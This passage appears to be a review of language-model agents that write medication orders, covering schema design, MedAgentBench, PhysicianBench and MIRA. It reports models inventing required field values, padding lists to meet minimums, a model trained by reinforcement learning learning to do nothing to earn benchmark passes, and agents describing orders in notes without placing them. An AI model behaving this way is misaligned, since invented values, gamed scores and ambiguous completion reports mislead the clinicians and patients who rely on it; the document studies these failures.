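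The "insufficient evidence" option did not help most of the other models. Nine open-weight models still invented answers in 60–100% of trials with it available, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 90%. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 9%. Usman also ran five of the open-weight models with constrained decoding, so that they could not refuse by replying in prose. In the three fields that required an invention, these five models never chose the option or left the field empty.

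Usman gave GPT-5.5 support tickets for untranscribed phone calls. It invented a value for the enumerated field "customer sentiment" in all 20 trials, but never invented a quotation for the free-text field, where it could write that none was available. A list of frequencies limited to "once", "twice a day" and "four times a day" has the same weakness. It prevents misspellings but gives the model no way to record that the clinician did not specify a frequency.

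Questions about public opinion differ greatly from drug orders, and behaviour did not carry over even between Usman's two sets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually invented the reaction to a post but always refused to invent a customer's words. Newer models may also do better. A hospital would have to test the model it intends to use on its own order forms, with some information removed.

Developers sometimes tell a model to guess when it can't find a required value. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test in which models extract data from images, includes a prompt that tells the model to use the schema's default if there is one, and otherwise the first value on an enumerated list. This is harmless in a test of formatting, but it could give a medication order the wrong status or route. The first value in FHIR's list of statuses is "active", and "intravenous" comes before "oral" in an alphabetical list of routes.

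Minimum counts create similar pressure. *Padding to k* (2026) tested eight open-weight models on extracting lists from documents, sometimes with a schema that stated a minimum number of entries. When a model had produced exactly the right list without a minimum, it padded the list about 35% of the time after the schema added a minimum that the document could not meet. If a hospital's schema required at least one order in every response to a potassium request, a model might order the drug for a patient whose level is 3.6.

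dottxt's *Optional Fields*, written by a company that makes structured-output software, advises developers to require only the fields the application cannot work without. For a medication order this advice needs some care, because no one can safely give a drug without a dose or a frequency. A better arrangement is to let the model leave the frequency empty in its call and have the application ask the clinician for it before creating the order. OpenAI's strict mode originally made this harder, since it required every field to be present, although a developer can get the same effect by accepting an explicit "null" as a value.

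#### Asking instead of calling

Unlike a form, an agent can ask the clinician instead of making a call. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured how often models ask instead of making a call, using 223 pairs of tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Each pair contained the same request twice, once with everything the model needed and once with a value or a function missing. The correct call would have changed something, for example by placing a stock order or moving a file.

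When something was missing, GPT-5.4 avoided such a call in 78.0% of cases, and the six other models did so in 52.0–66.8%. When nothing was missing, GPT-5.4 and the small gemma-4-E4B failed to make the call most often, and GPT-5.4 failed in 16.6% of those cases. In a hospital, these failures would mean late or missing orders.

The leaderboard's official score doesn't show any of this, because its scoring software skips the turn on which the model should ask. GPT-5.4 was the best of the seven models at telling complete requests from incomplete ones on these tasks, but it came sixth by official score. When Liu and Han added one line telling it not to ask, its official score rose by 13.5–23.5 points, depending on the category. It also went ahead with a world-changing call on 22.8% of requests with a missing value, up from 11.4%. A hospital that chooses a model by this score could end up with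 one that guesses missing values.

### Long lists and similar options

An enumerated drug field has a different problem, because a hospital's formulary, the list of drugs it keeps or approves for use, can be very long. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested open-weight models with between 5 and 160 options on several tasks, including diagnosis from hospital records. As the list grew, accuracy fell on every task and the models increasingly favoured options near the top. Adding the same amount of irrelevant text reduced accuracy much less, so the decline came largely from the number of competing options.

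Stronger models seem to lose less accuracy as the number of options grows. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026), a commercially hosted model sorted customers' requests with 99.0% accuracy when it had 5 options and 91.3% when it had 150. An error rate near 9% would still be far too high for choosing drugs.

*JevCascade* (2026) attributes most of the difficulty to options that are nearly the same, so the menu's length may not be the main cause. On a similar sorting task, a model with 0.8 billion parameters was right 86.4% of the time with random menus of 15 options, while a model five times its size was right 80.0% of the time with all 150. Menus of the likeliest candidates were harder because they grouped the options that are easiest to confuse.

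A drug search for "potassium chloride" may return tablets, capsules, liquids and infusions in several strengths, all plausible. Keeping only the closest matches would leave the confusing options in the list, so the application should use information it already has to remove entries. For example, it should remove every infusion when the order is for an oral drug.

Asking the model to choose a category first, and then an item within it, can reduce accuracy. In *JevCascade*, accuracy on a set of 50 question types fell from 36.8% to 27.0%. The hosted model's accuracy in the other study fell to 67.3%, mostly because it chose the wrong category and could not recover. Lin and colleagues had more success by having the model compare options in small groups over several stages. With 160 options, this raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by about 20 percentage points, as did repeating the question with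 the options in a different order. Both methods need extra calls to the model.

### Fields that software fills in

A model can't get a field wrong if it never fills it in. In the potassium order, the application could take the patient from the chart the clinician has open, and the server could set the status to "draft". The formulary entry for the chosen product could supply the drug code, the unit and the permitted routes. Code could fetch the latest blood test and work out the dose. A hospital that did all of this would no longer need to give the model a general function for creating orders. It could offer a narrow one:

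```
function:   draft_oral_potassium_replacement
fields:     none
```

If the latest potassium result is 2.8, the code behind this function creates a draft for 70 mEq. If the result is 3.6, it creates no draft and returns the reason. The agent can no longer mix up two patients, use yesterday's result or write "mg". It can still call the function when the clinician wanted only a blood test, fail to call it, or report an order that it never placed.

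The evidence for this design is mostly indirect. Babu and Iyer's office agents made almost no wrong calls when they saw only the function they needed next, and Tzanis and Klontzas's agents, which picked values from lists, never invented one. Older models were also poor at writing whole FHIR records. In *Using a Diverse Test Suite to Assess Large Language Models* (2025), Idrissi-Yaghir, Arzideh and colleagues reported that GPT-4o answered 94% of multiple-choice questions about FHIR correctly. But when models had to turn a clinical note into FHIR records, the best, GPT-4.5-preview, scored only 0.36 out of 1 for agreement with the originals. Current models would probably do much better, and the notes may have lacked some details because GPT-4o had written them from the original records. Even so, a general write function gives a model far more chances to make mistakes than a narrow one.

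A field can still be wrong when software fills it instead of the model. If the clinician has the wrong chart open, the application will put the wrong patient on every order, even if the clinician typed the right name in the request. The application should compare the name in the request with the one on the chart and stop if they differ. A mistake in the dose formula affects every patient who gets the order, unlike a model's occasional error, but it is easier to find because a pharmacist can test the formula on a few dozen potassium levels before anyone uses it.

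The hospital would also need a separate narrow function for each of oral potassium, potassium infusion, magnesium and phosphate, and someone would have to update the code whenever the hospital changed a protocol. With enough of these functions, the model would again have to choose from a long list of similar ones, which is where models in earlier tests chose wrongly.

Some orders fit no template. A patient with weak kidneys may need half the usual potassium, and a course of steroids may need a dose that falls every few days. HL7 gives the example of an anti-sickness drug that a nurse may give either by mouth or into a vein, depending on the patient's condition. In FHIR, this order requires two linked requests. A patient may also need a drug that is not on the formulary. Clinicians will have to enter orders themselves more often as the restrictions tighten. Utah's pilot of AI prescription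 renewals similarly restricts which medicines the AI can renew.

Using a free-text field for special instructions to solve the problem may make the order harder to check. The sample order in Oystehr's documentation gives the dosage only as a line of text, so a dose limit that compares numbers can't check it. Free text can also contradict the rest of the order. If the dose field contains 70 mEq and the instructions are to give half, the software will check the 70 mEq and the nurse will have to decide which to follow.

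If the agent has no way to report that no template fits, it may force the request into the nearest one, as Tzanis and Klontzas's models often did. Adding a function that sends the clinician's request unchanged to the ordinary order-entry screen, with a note that no template fits, could reduce that risk. The clinician would then enter the order by hand, with the EHR's usual alerts.

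## MedAgentBench: ordering tasks in a simulated health record

The potassium task comes from MedAgentBench, the test that Jiang and colleagues at Stanford published in 2025. Other researchers have since redesigned the agent, added tasks, corrected the grading and used the tasks to train models. Much of what is known about language models that write orders therefore depends on this test's design, including its mistakes.

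### The tasks and how software grades them

Physicians wrote the 300 tasks, which fall into ten types of 30 tasks each. The simulated record contains 785,207 entries for 100 real patients, with identifying details removed and dates shifted. Five types only require reading the record, such as finding a patient's record number or averaging recent glucose results. The other five can also require writing to it: recording a blood pressure, referring a patient to orthopaedic surgery, replacing magnesium through a vein, replacing potassium by mouth, and ordering a new HbA1c test (a measure of average blood glucose) if the last one is more than a year old. Only the magnesium and potassium types can lead to a medication order.

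The agent has nine functions and up to eight rounds per task. In the original version, it writes a line of text instead of making a structured function call. The line begins with GET, POST or FINISH, followed by an address or an answer in a fixed format. Jiang and colleagues count only one attempt at each task because one wrong action can have serious consequences for a patient.

MedAgentBench sends GET requests to a working FHIR server, but not POST requests. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues explain in *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) that Jiang and colleagues chose not to change the server's contents because restarting it takes about 90 seconds. The test software checks only that the POST contains readable JSON, then returns a success message to the agent. A grading program later applies its rules to the text of the request.

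This keeps the record identical for every task, but it also means an agent can get a success message for an order that a real server would refuse. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent the same referral to two addresses on the test's own server. The server created the referral at the address for that resource type and returned an error at the general address. An agent taking the test would have seen a success message both times and had no reason to try again. The two small models they tested used the wrong address in some runs, but in none of the 251 runs that passed.

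### The first results

Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* (2025) lists the first scores for 12 models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 led with 69.67%, followed by GPT-4o with 64.00% and DeepSeek-V3 with 62.67%. Claude passed 85.33% of the reading tasks but only 54.00% of the tasks in the five types that can involve writing to the record. Much stronger models have since replaced all 12.

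The ranking suggests that the test measured more than clinical ability. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 62.00% of the tasks, while the newer Gemini 2.0 Pro passed 18.00%. The newer model is unlikely to have known so much less about medicine. Many errors across models were in format: a malformed web address, a missing field, or a number returned as text ("10" instead of 10). The grader failed these answers even when the clinical reasoning was right.

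Kameron Black, a physician who worked on the test, told Stanford HAI that before anyone uses such agents, "we need to know how often and what type of errors are made". An overall pass rate shows only how often agents fail the tasks in this test, not what types of errors they make.

### Version 2: a better agent and 300 more tasks

In *MedAgentBench v2*, Chen, Postelnik and colleagues kept the simulated record and redesigned the agent around GPT-4.1. They replaced the hand-written web requests with a structured function for each kind of search or order. They also added a calculator and a function to return the final answer in the right format. New instructions told the model to write a plan first and to act only when every condition in the request was met. The agent passed 91.0% of the original tasks.

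The researchers then gave the agent a memory. When it failed a task, a model compared the request, the agent's output and the expected result, and wrote a correction of one to three sentences. Software added these corrections to the agent's instructions for later tasks. The overall pass rate rose to 98.0%, and to 100% on the potassium and HbA1c tasks.

The memory corrected the agent's misreading of the potassium request, which was to replace potassium if the level is low and to "pair this order" with a blood test the next morning. Before it had the memory, the agent ordered the blood test even for patients with normal potassium, because it treated the sentence about the test as a separate instruction. Chen, Postelnik and colleagues concede that a person could misread it too. The HbA1c request doesn't specify what to do if the patient has never had the test. The grader requires a new order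 in that case, and the memory included this rule.

A hospital could correct an agent in the same way, and would probably need to, since every hospital has unwritten conventions. But these corrections were based on knowing what the grader would accept, and the tasks within a type are nearly identical apart from the patient. The 98.0% result shows that GPT-4.1 could follow a clarified instruction, but it is much weaker evidence of how the agent would handle a new ambiguous request before anyone had corrected it.

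The 300 new tasks began as drafts by OpenAI's o3 model, which worked from the full records of two patients. A physician picked the ten most clinically relevant types, and the team made 30 versions of each by substituting randomly chosen patients. The new types include cancelling a duplicate order for heparin, starting thyroid hormone under a protocol, and adding naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, for patients on opioids. The person who ran the agent had not seen these tasks while designing it. The agent passed 266 of the 300, or 88.67%.

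### An agent that does nothing

Substituting random patients also created many tasks in which the correct response was to leave the record alone, because most patients do not have a duplicate heparin order or an untreated thyroid problem. In their July 2026 audit, Mantravadi and colleagues found that 70–97% of the tasks in four of the new types needed no action.

They then ran an agent that immediately finished every task with an empty answer, without reading anything. It passed 41.7% of the 600 tasks in the two sets combined. That is higher than the scores of several models in the first results, but those models took only the original 300 tasks, where empty answers may have passed less often.

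The problem gets worse when developers use the test for training. Mantravadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the uncorrected tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for runs that pass. Within 200 training steps, the model had learned to do nothing. It passed none of the tasks that required action, but its developers would still have seen a respectable overall score.

To correct this, they removed tasks until no task type had more no-action cases than action cases. They also added missing format rules to some instructions and fixed a grading program that used the current date instead of the date in the simulated record. The corrected set, version 3, has 508 tasks, and the do-nothing agent passes 8.9% of them. The table gives results on this set for one attempt per task.

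| Model | All 508 tasks | 463 tasks that need action | 45 tasks that need none |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.1% | 76.5% | 95.6% |
| GPT-4o | 74.2% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 62.2% | 61.3% | 71.1% |
| Mistral Large | 50.4% | 49.0% | 64.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.6% | 23.8% | 66.7% |
| Do-nothing agent | 8.9% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were better at avoiding unnecessary changes to the record than at making required ones. GPT-4o, a much older model, made unnecessary changes more often. An overall score would not show this difference, which matters to a hospital because unneeded orders and missing orders endanger different patients.

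"Action" here includes looking up a value in the record, such as a patient's age. Some of the 463 tasks ask only for that, so 77.3% is not the share of orders that GPT-5.5 got right. Claude's low score is also misleading, because the test software rejected most of its responses for not being in the required text format.

Some of the audit's figures are inconsistent. The do-nothing agent originally passed 41.7% of 600 tasks, or 250. The correction removed only 92 tasks, yet the agent passes just 45 of the remaining 508. Even if it had passed all 92 removed tasks, that leaves 113 lost passes, which the changes to instructions and dates that Mantravadi and colleagues describe do not obviously explain. GPT-5.5's results by task type also average about 73% on the tasks that need action, rather than the reported 77.3%. These discrepancies reduce confidence in the exact percentages but do not affect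 the main finding that doing nothing earned far too many passes.

### Potassium passes, magnesium fails

In both types of medication order, the agent must read a blood test, compare it with a threshold and order replacement potassium or magnesium according to a dosing rule. The results for the two types differed greatly. On the corrected set, GPT-5.5 passed 97% of the 30 potassium tasks but none of the 14 intravenous magnesium tasks that Mantravadi and colleagues classed as needing action. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models also passed none of the magnesium tasks, and GPT-4o passed 21%.

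#### Exact codes

Mantravadi and colleagues attribute models' failures on the magnesium order to its drug code. The order must contain the National Drug Code 0338-1715-40, and the grader gives no credit for the right drug under another code. They argue that this code was missing from the models' training data, and that models do well on the orthopaedic referral, which also needs an exact code, because the data included that one.

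Jiang and colleagues supply the codes with the tasks, so a model should be able to copy them. The potassium order also needs an exact drug code, and the same models pass it. If the magnesium code was in the instructions, failure to recall it can't explain why five of six models failed the magnesium order every time.

The naloxone task does not support the argument either. Mantravadi and colleagues put it in the same group, but they report GPT-5.5's pass rate as 0% in their text and 100% in their table. They also give it the code for an orthopaedic referral. Chen, Postelnik and colleagues print an example in which the instructions describe the order as "naloxone nasal spray 4 mg" and give no code. Qwen3-8B kept inventing codes for this same task during training, so that behaviour may partly reflect a grading mistake.

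#### Undocumented format rules

The grader also enforces rules that the original instructions left out. It accepts the route only as plain text, such as "IV" or "oral", but in FHIR the route is a structure that can hold a code and a description. A model that followed the standard would therefore fail, and a strict server might reject an order that the grader passes.

This rule probably explains many failures in the original test, where it applied to both potassium and magnesium. It explains failures in the corrected set less well, because Mantravadi and colleagues added the missing rules to the instructions for both, and potassium then reached 97% while magnesium stayed at zero.

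Something specific to the magnesium order could still be at fault. Its dose rises in steps with the severity of the deficiency, whereas the potassium dose comes from one formula. An infusion also needs a rate, so the model must enter another value in exactly the form the grader expects. On another task, which asks for two average heart rates, all six models scored zero even after the correction, so the problem is more likely to be in the test than in the models' medical knowledge.

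#### What counts as "low"

A third possibility is that the models use a different cutoff for low magnesium than the grader does. The models are told to order magnesium if the level is "low". One of the sample corrections that Chen, Postelnik and colleagues wrote for their agent's memory defines low as below 1.5 mg/dL. Many laboratories set the lower limit of normal higher, so two competent clinicians could treat a patient with a level of 1.6 mg/dL differently. This could explain some failures, but not those in patients whose level was low by any definition.

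The results with memory suggest that the cause, whatever it was, is easy to fix. With a few sentences in memory about what the grader expected, GPT-4.1 reached 96.67% on the four hardest task types, which include magnesium, and 100% on two of the others. If the 96.67% covers all 120 tasks of these four types, the agent failed at most four of the 30 magnesium tasks.

Nobody has published a breakdown of which field the grader rejected in each of the 14 failed magnesium orders, though it would be simple to make and would show why they failed. The cause matters to a hospital because a wrong code could order the wrong product and a wrong threshold could leave a patient untreated, but a route written as a structure instead of plain text would harm no one if the hospital's software can read it.

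#### How many tasks need an order

A more serious problem with the comparison is that sources disagree about how many of these patients needed a drug. Mantravadi and colleagues count all 30 potassium tasks and 14 magnesium tasks as needing action. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, reports that only three of the original 300 tasks require a medication order. To have enough orders to study, Ghafouri wrote 15 more tasks for patients whose records showed a need for potassium or magnesium.

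The audit's count looks too high, at least for potassium. Chen, Postelnik and colleagues print their agent's reasoning on a potassium task in which the patient's level was 4.1, well above the threshold of 3.5. They also say the agent's typical mistake on these tasks was ordering potassium for patients who did not need it.

If Ghafouri is right, the 97% mostly measures whether models avoid ordering potassium for patients whose level is normal. It would then be weak evidence that they can calculate a dose of 70 mEq and write the order correctly. The magnesium result would also be even harder to explain, because a model that correctly ordered nothing should have passed.

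Writing the order may still be the hard part for some models, judging from Ghafouri's own runs. The study used 34 examples of correct medication orders and took them from two open-weight agents, gpt-oss 120B and Qwen3 32B, wherever a suitable run existed. Only two came from the agents, and a script produced the other 32. The two agents are not the strongest models, however, and Ghafouri accepted only runs that also passed a stricter check than the benchmark's own.

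### One model, several scores

Newer models score far higher on the original tasks than the first 12 did. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Cura 1T*, report July 2026 scores of 93.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, 91.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 89.4% for GPT-5.5. Their own healthcare model, Cura 1T, scored 94.0%, completing one more task than Claude. They had used failures on this test to decide what further training data to create, but kept the test tasks out of training. The best models of December 2026 are newer than all of these and may well do better.

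Before extra training, Cura 1T's base model passed 84.7% of MedAgentBench tasks. It often identified the right clinical action but wrote a request with a missing field, a wrong code or contents that did not match the instruction. A specialised version trained on similar requests for invented patients reached 97.3%, although part of the gain came from fixing an error in the test set-up. The final model scored lower than this version because it also had to maintain its performance on other medical tests.

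Scores for the same model vary so much between studies that a figure means little without a description of the software around it.

| Model | Score | Tasks | Software around the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.5% | Original, held-out portion | No added instructions (Moll and colleagues) |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.9% | Original, held-out portion | Instructions learned from earlier failures (Moll and colleagues) |
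| GPT-4.1 | 91.0% | Original 300 | Redesigned functions and instructions (Chen, Postelnik and colleagues) |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | Corrected 508 | Original text format (Mantravadi and colleagues) |
| GPT-5.5 | About 16% | Corrected, training portion | Their own function-call format (Mantravadi and colleagues) |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.4% | Original | Function calls in the model's usual format (Chen, Qi and colleagues) |

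The first two rows come from *GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a way for an agent to write its own instructions. After each batch of practice tasks, a model sorts the failures by cause and proposes a change to a short list of written rules. The software tests the change on tasks the agent previously failed and tasks it previously passed. It keeps the change only if the agent gains more than it loses and fails no more of the previously passed tasks than before.

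With these rules, GPT-5.4 at a low reasoning setting rose from 45.1% to 85.4%, and gpt-oss-120b from 40.6% to 88.8%. The final lists averaged about five rules. Because the models were not retrained, most of the original failures must have come from missing information about how this particular record and grader worked. The rules did not always transfer to other tasks. GPT-4.1 reached only 27.2% on task types it had not practised, and its score did not improve on the version 2 tasks.

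A hospital may be able to turn a poor agent into a fairly good one by giving it a page of local rules. But a score that someone else obtained with different rules and software is a poor guide to how the same model will perform in the hospital's own health record.

### What a pass shows about safety

An agent passes a task if, on a single attempt, it gives the expected answer or writes a request that meets the grader's rules. Most tasks require finding the right patient, reading the right data and applying a written rule, and recent models do this reliably enough that the test is nearly too easy. Moll and colleagues say the scores measure "procedural reliability" rather than clinical correctness or benefit to patients.

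The grader doesn't check many of the steps leading to an order. It will pass an order even if the agent never read the blood test that should have come first. Ghafouri confirmed this by removing that step from correct runs. The grader also cannot check how an order would change the record. In one version 2 task, the agent must stop the older of two heparin orders, and the expected solution is to POST a new MedicationRequest for the same drug with the status "cancelled". On an ordinary FHIR server, a POST creates a new entry and leaves existing ones unchanged, so the agent would pass even though the patient could still have two active orders for a blood thinner.

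Some failures are harmless. When a patient had no recent heart rate readings, the version 2 agent returned "-1" once and was marked wrong because the expected answer contained it twice.

A single attempt also can't show whether the agent would do the same thing again. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 50 of the original tasks five times each on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, with identical requests each time. At a common setting for randomness in the output, Llama wrote at least one order in 43 of the tasks, and in all 43 the orders differed between runs. In 26 it placed an order on some runs and none on others. The dose changed in three tasks and the medication in five.

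In 22 of the 43 tasks, the grader marked every run as a fail, so the score did not reflect the changes. Both models are small and failed most of their runs at that setting, where Llama passed 18% and Qwen 30%. Neither model changed the substance of an order on a task that it passed every time. It is still unknown whether a strong model that passes a task once will write the same order on its next hundred attempts, which is what would matter most to a hospital.

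Requests on a ward are also less explicit than those in the benchmark, and a clinician may type only "check labs". The version 2 instructions forbid the agent to ask clarifying questions and require it to always answer. An agent that asked what "low" meant would fail, even where a careful colleague would ask.

Following the potassium rule is also not enough for safe prescribing. *Don't stop the heart*, a preprint on language models and potassium dosing, argues that a test built on a single rule does not reflect the clinical complexity or the safety concerns, because even small dosing errors can cause fatal heart rhythms.

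Chen, Postelnik and colleagues suggest that agents need more than 95% accuracy for clinical use, which their own agent achieved with memory. It still failed 2% of tasks, and the pass rate weights every failure equally, whether the answer is missing a bracket or orders a tenfold overdose. The researchers recommend that agents present new and discontinued medication orders as suggestions and leave the decision to a physician.

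## PhysicianBench and MIRA: orders at the end of long clinical cases

A MedAgentBench task usually specifies which drug to consider and how to calculate the dose. A clinician first has to decide whether a drug is the right treatment, using information that may be spread over years of notes, blood tests and earlier prescriptions. In three tests from 2026, the order comes at the end of a longer case like this, so an agent can fail by making the wrong decision or by making the right one and not acting on it.

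### Orders checked in the record

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor sends a specialist a written question and the specialist reads the patient's record and replies with advice. The tasks cover 21 specialties, and 26 of the tasks are mainly about prescribing (starting a drug, adjusting a regimen or treating an acute problem). A panel of 11 physicians reviewed the tasks.

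The agent has 14 functions. Nine search the record, and one saves a text file, usually the agent's assessment or treatment plan. The other four create medication orders, orders for tests or referrals, appointments, and messages. A task takes about 27 calls on average.

Each task runs on its own FHIR server, and a POST request creates an entry there. After the run, a grading program searches the server for a new medication order with the right drug name, a dose in the right range and the right frequency. This design avoids two weaknesses of MedAgentBench, whose software reports success without creating anything and whose grader accepts only one exact drug code.

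As in MedAgentBench, no function stops or changes an existing order. Nine of the prescribing tasks involve adjusting a regimen, but an agent can raise a dose only by adding a second order alongside the first.

Liu and colleagues divided the tasks into 670 checkpoints, each covering one step, such as finding a blood test, interpreting it, creating an order or documenting the plan. Code checks the orders, while a language model grades most of the reasoning and the documentation against a rubric. An agent passes a task only if it passes every checkpoint. The table shows results from May 2026 for eight of the 12 models.

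| Model | Passed on one attempt | Passed on all three attempts | Prescribing tasks, one attempt | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28.0% | 41.0% | 41.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 18.0% | 28.2% | 25.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 18.0% | 26.9% | 16.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 13.0% | 26.9% | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 6.0% | 14.1% | 35.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17.0% | 5.0% | 10.3% | 42.4 |
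| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 3.0% | 5.1% | 30.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 5.3% | 1.0% | 7.7% | 16.7 |

These scores are far below the same models' scores on MedAgentBench, where Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, passed 78.1% of the corrected tasks. All of the models tested are older than the best models available in December 2026, which may do much better.

A failed task does not necessarily contain a dangerous order, because a note that leaves out one required item also fails. The drop from 46.3% to 28.0% is harder to excuse, because on many tasks GPT-5.5 succeeded on one attempt and failed on another, even though the patient, instruction and functions were the same each time. A hospital could therefore learn little about the agent's next attempt from one good result on a difficult case.

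Liu and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.6 to find out why GPT-5.5 did better. Claude more often contradicted the chart. It said one patient was not taking a drug to reduce stomach acid, although the record listed one, pantoprazole. An agent that makes this mistake could order the same treatment twice. GPT-5.5 made more calls on the tasks where it did better, and Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that it looked more deeply into the record. More calls are not enough, though, since Kimi K2.6 made as many as GPT-5.5 and passed 17.0% of tasks.

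### Orders described in a note but never placed

Averaged over the 12 models, 50.4% of the failed checkpoints concerned clinical reasoning, 18.8% creating orders (which Liu and colleagues call "action execution"), 18.4% documentation and 12.4% finding data. GPT-5.5 had a smaller share of its failures in reasoning (42.5%), a larger share in documentation (28.1%) and a similar share in creating orders (19.4%).

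Liu and colleagues also sorted the failures of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 by cause. The agents rarely reached outright wrong conclusions. More often they were broadly right but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. When creating orders, their main problem was what Liu and colleagues call an "output gap", in which the agent writes the correct action in its note but never creates the matching entry in the record.

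In the potassium example, the agent would write "replace potassium, 70 mEq by mouth" in its plan and stop, so the pharmacy would receive no order. A doctor who read the plan might enter the order by hand or assume the agent had already placed it.

This is also a false completion only if the agent reports the order as placed, and plans are often ambiguous about that. "Start potassium" could be a recommendation to the doctor or a description of something the agent has just done.

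#### A patient with adrenal insufficiency

Liu and colleagues show one run by Claude Opus 4.6 in detail. The patient is a 69-year-old woman whose adrenal glands produce too little cortisol. To replace it, she takes 10 mg of hydrocortisone in the morning and 5 mg in the evening. She has written to her clinic about tiredness, unstable blood pressure, a fast heart rate and poor appetite. Acting as her endocrinologist, the agent has to find the cause of the deficiency, judge whether her dose is high enough, and save a plan that covers dose changes, tests, referrals and what to do if she does not improve.

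The cause determines which drugs she needs. In primary adrenal insufficiency, disease damages the adrenal glands, and patients usually also lack aldosterone, a hormone that regulates salt and potassium. They take fludrocortisone to replace it. In secondary insufficiency, the glands are healthy but don't get the signal to make cortisol. They still make aldosterone, so the patient does not need fludrocortisone.

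The agent searched her diagnoses, drugs, blood tests and notes. According to one note, she had secondary adrenal insufficiency, which her doctors attributed to steroid eye drops and opioids. The agent called this note very informative but then concluded that she had the primary form, largely because her level of renin, a hormone involved in blood pressure, was high. The data also included an aldosterone result of 37 ng/dL, which is not low.

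Its plan raised the morning hydrocortisone to 15 mg and added 0.1 mg of fludrocortisone a day, although the patient's blood pressure had already reached 164. Liu and colleagues warn that fludrocortisone can cause high blood pressure, low potassium and fluid overload in such a patient.

Liu and colleagues list six checkpoints for this task on the project's website, and the agent passed two. It failed one because it never ordered the cardiology referral mentioned in the plan. None of the checkpoints required a medication order. The calls printed for this run include no order for the new hydrocortisone dose or the fludrocortisone, so both changes apparently existed only in the saved plan.

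The missing referral is an ambiguous example. Liu and colleagues describe it as urgent, but the part of the plan they print recommends cardiology only if her blood pressure is still poorly controlled after four to six weeks. If the agent meant this, it had no reason to order a referral that day. The task also asked for a plan saved to a file, which an agent could reasonably take as a request for advice. Some output gaps may therefore come from unclear instructions about whether the agent should place orders or only recommend them. A hospital could prevent this confusion by stating in each request which orders it expects the agent to create.

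The gap between the agent's plan and the orders it placed also protected this patient, because the full plan included a drug that could harm her. If developers fix only this gap, agents will place more of the orders they plan, including the wrong ones. Because about half of the failures are in reasoning, that could do more harm than good unless someone checks the orders before they take effect.

#### Whether better models place more of their orders

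The share of failures involving orders varied little between models, from 14.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 20.6% for GPT-5.4. Liu and colleagues conclude that turning a decision into an order is a problem "largely independent of model capability". If so, hospitals could not expect a more capable model to solve it.

The figures do not support this conclusion because they show order failures only as a share of each model's total failures. A model that fails less often overall can have the same share with far fewer order failures. For example, if 20% of each model's failures concern orders, a model that fails 200 checkpoints has 40 order failures, while one that fails 50 has 10.

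A rough calculation for two of the tested models gives a similar result. Tasks have 6.7 checkpoints on average. If every checkpoint were equally hard and failures were independent, GPT-5.5's pass rate of 46.3% would mean about 73 failed checkpoints out of 670, and Grok 4.20's rate of 5.3% would mean about 238. Orders made up 19.4% of GPT-5.5's failures and 18.7% of Grok's, or about 14 failed orders for GPT-5.5 and 44 for Grok. These assumptions are too simple, since one early mistake often causes several later checkpoints to fail, but the nearly equal shares are compatible with a threefold difference in failed orders.

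Liu and colleagues' own comparison supports the same conclusion. GPT-5.5 made fewer errors than Claude Opus 4.6 in every subtype of every category, including output gaps. Orders still made up a larger share of GPT-5.5's failures (19.4%, against 17.4% for Claude Opus 4.6), because the difference between the models was proportionally larger for other failures.

The categories also mix causes. Liu and colleagues classify each failure by the checkpoint the agent missed, so if an agent chooses the wrong drug and orders it without error, the missing correct order counts as a failure of execution. To find out whether better models are better at acting on their decisions, someone would have to count how often the agent placed the order in only the cases where its decision was right.

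### MIRA: medication orders for emergency patients

MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action) is an agent that handles a simulated emergency visit from the first question to admission. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Kather and colleagues, *Nature*, June 2026) tested it on 574 cases from a Boston hospital. Each patient had one of eight conditions, including appendicitis, pneumonia and pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs). MIRA uses a model from the GPT-4o family, which is much older than the models in PhysicianBench.

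A second language model plays the patient, using the real patient's history. MIRA asks it questions, requests examinations and tests, and receives the results from the hospital's data. If the hospital never did a test, MIRA gets "N/A". MIRA then makes a diagnosis, orders drugs and procedures, and admits the patient. The drug orders are FHIR requests with separate fields for the dose, unit, frequency and route, but they stay inside the simulation.

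#### How the medication orders were scored

The main medication score covers the drugs patients already took at home. A hospital has to identify these and decide whether to continue each one, and omissions are common. Kather and colleagues chose home drugs because the correct answer is fairly stable, whereas hospital treatment varies with local guidelines and the drugs in stock.

Each patient's list of home drugs came from the hospital's discharge documents. A language model standardized the drug names, and software compared the list with MIRA's entries, first by drug name and then by dose, frequency and route. MIRA entered 95.2% of the drugs on the lists. Its doses matched in 95.6% of the comparisons, its frequencies in 92.8% and its routes in 96.4%. Every field matched for 88.0% of prescriptions.

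A mismatch was not always MIRA's mistake, because many lists left out a dose or frequency and MIRA sometimes supplied one. Kather and colleagues treat these values as clinical inferences, and many were probably reasonable. But if a patient takes an unusual dose at home, a plausible guess in the order would change the treatment without anyone having decided to.

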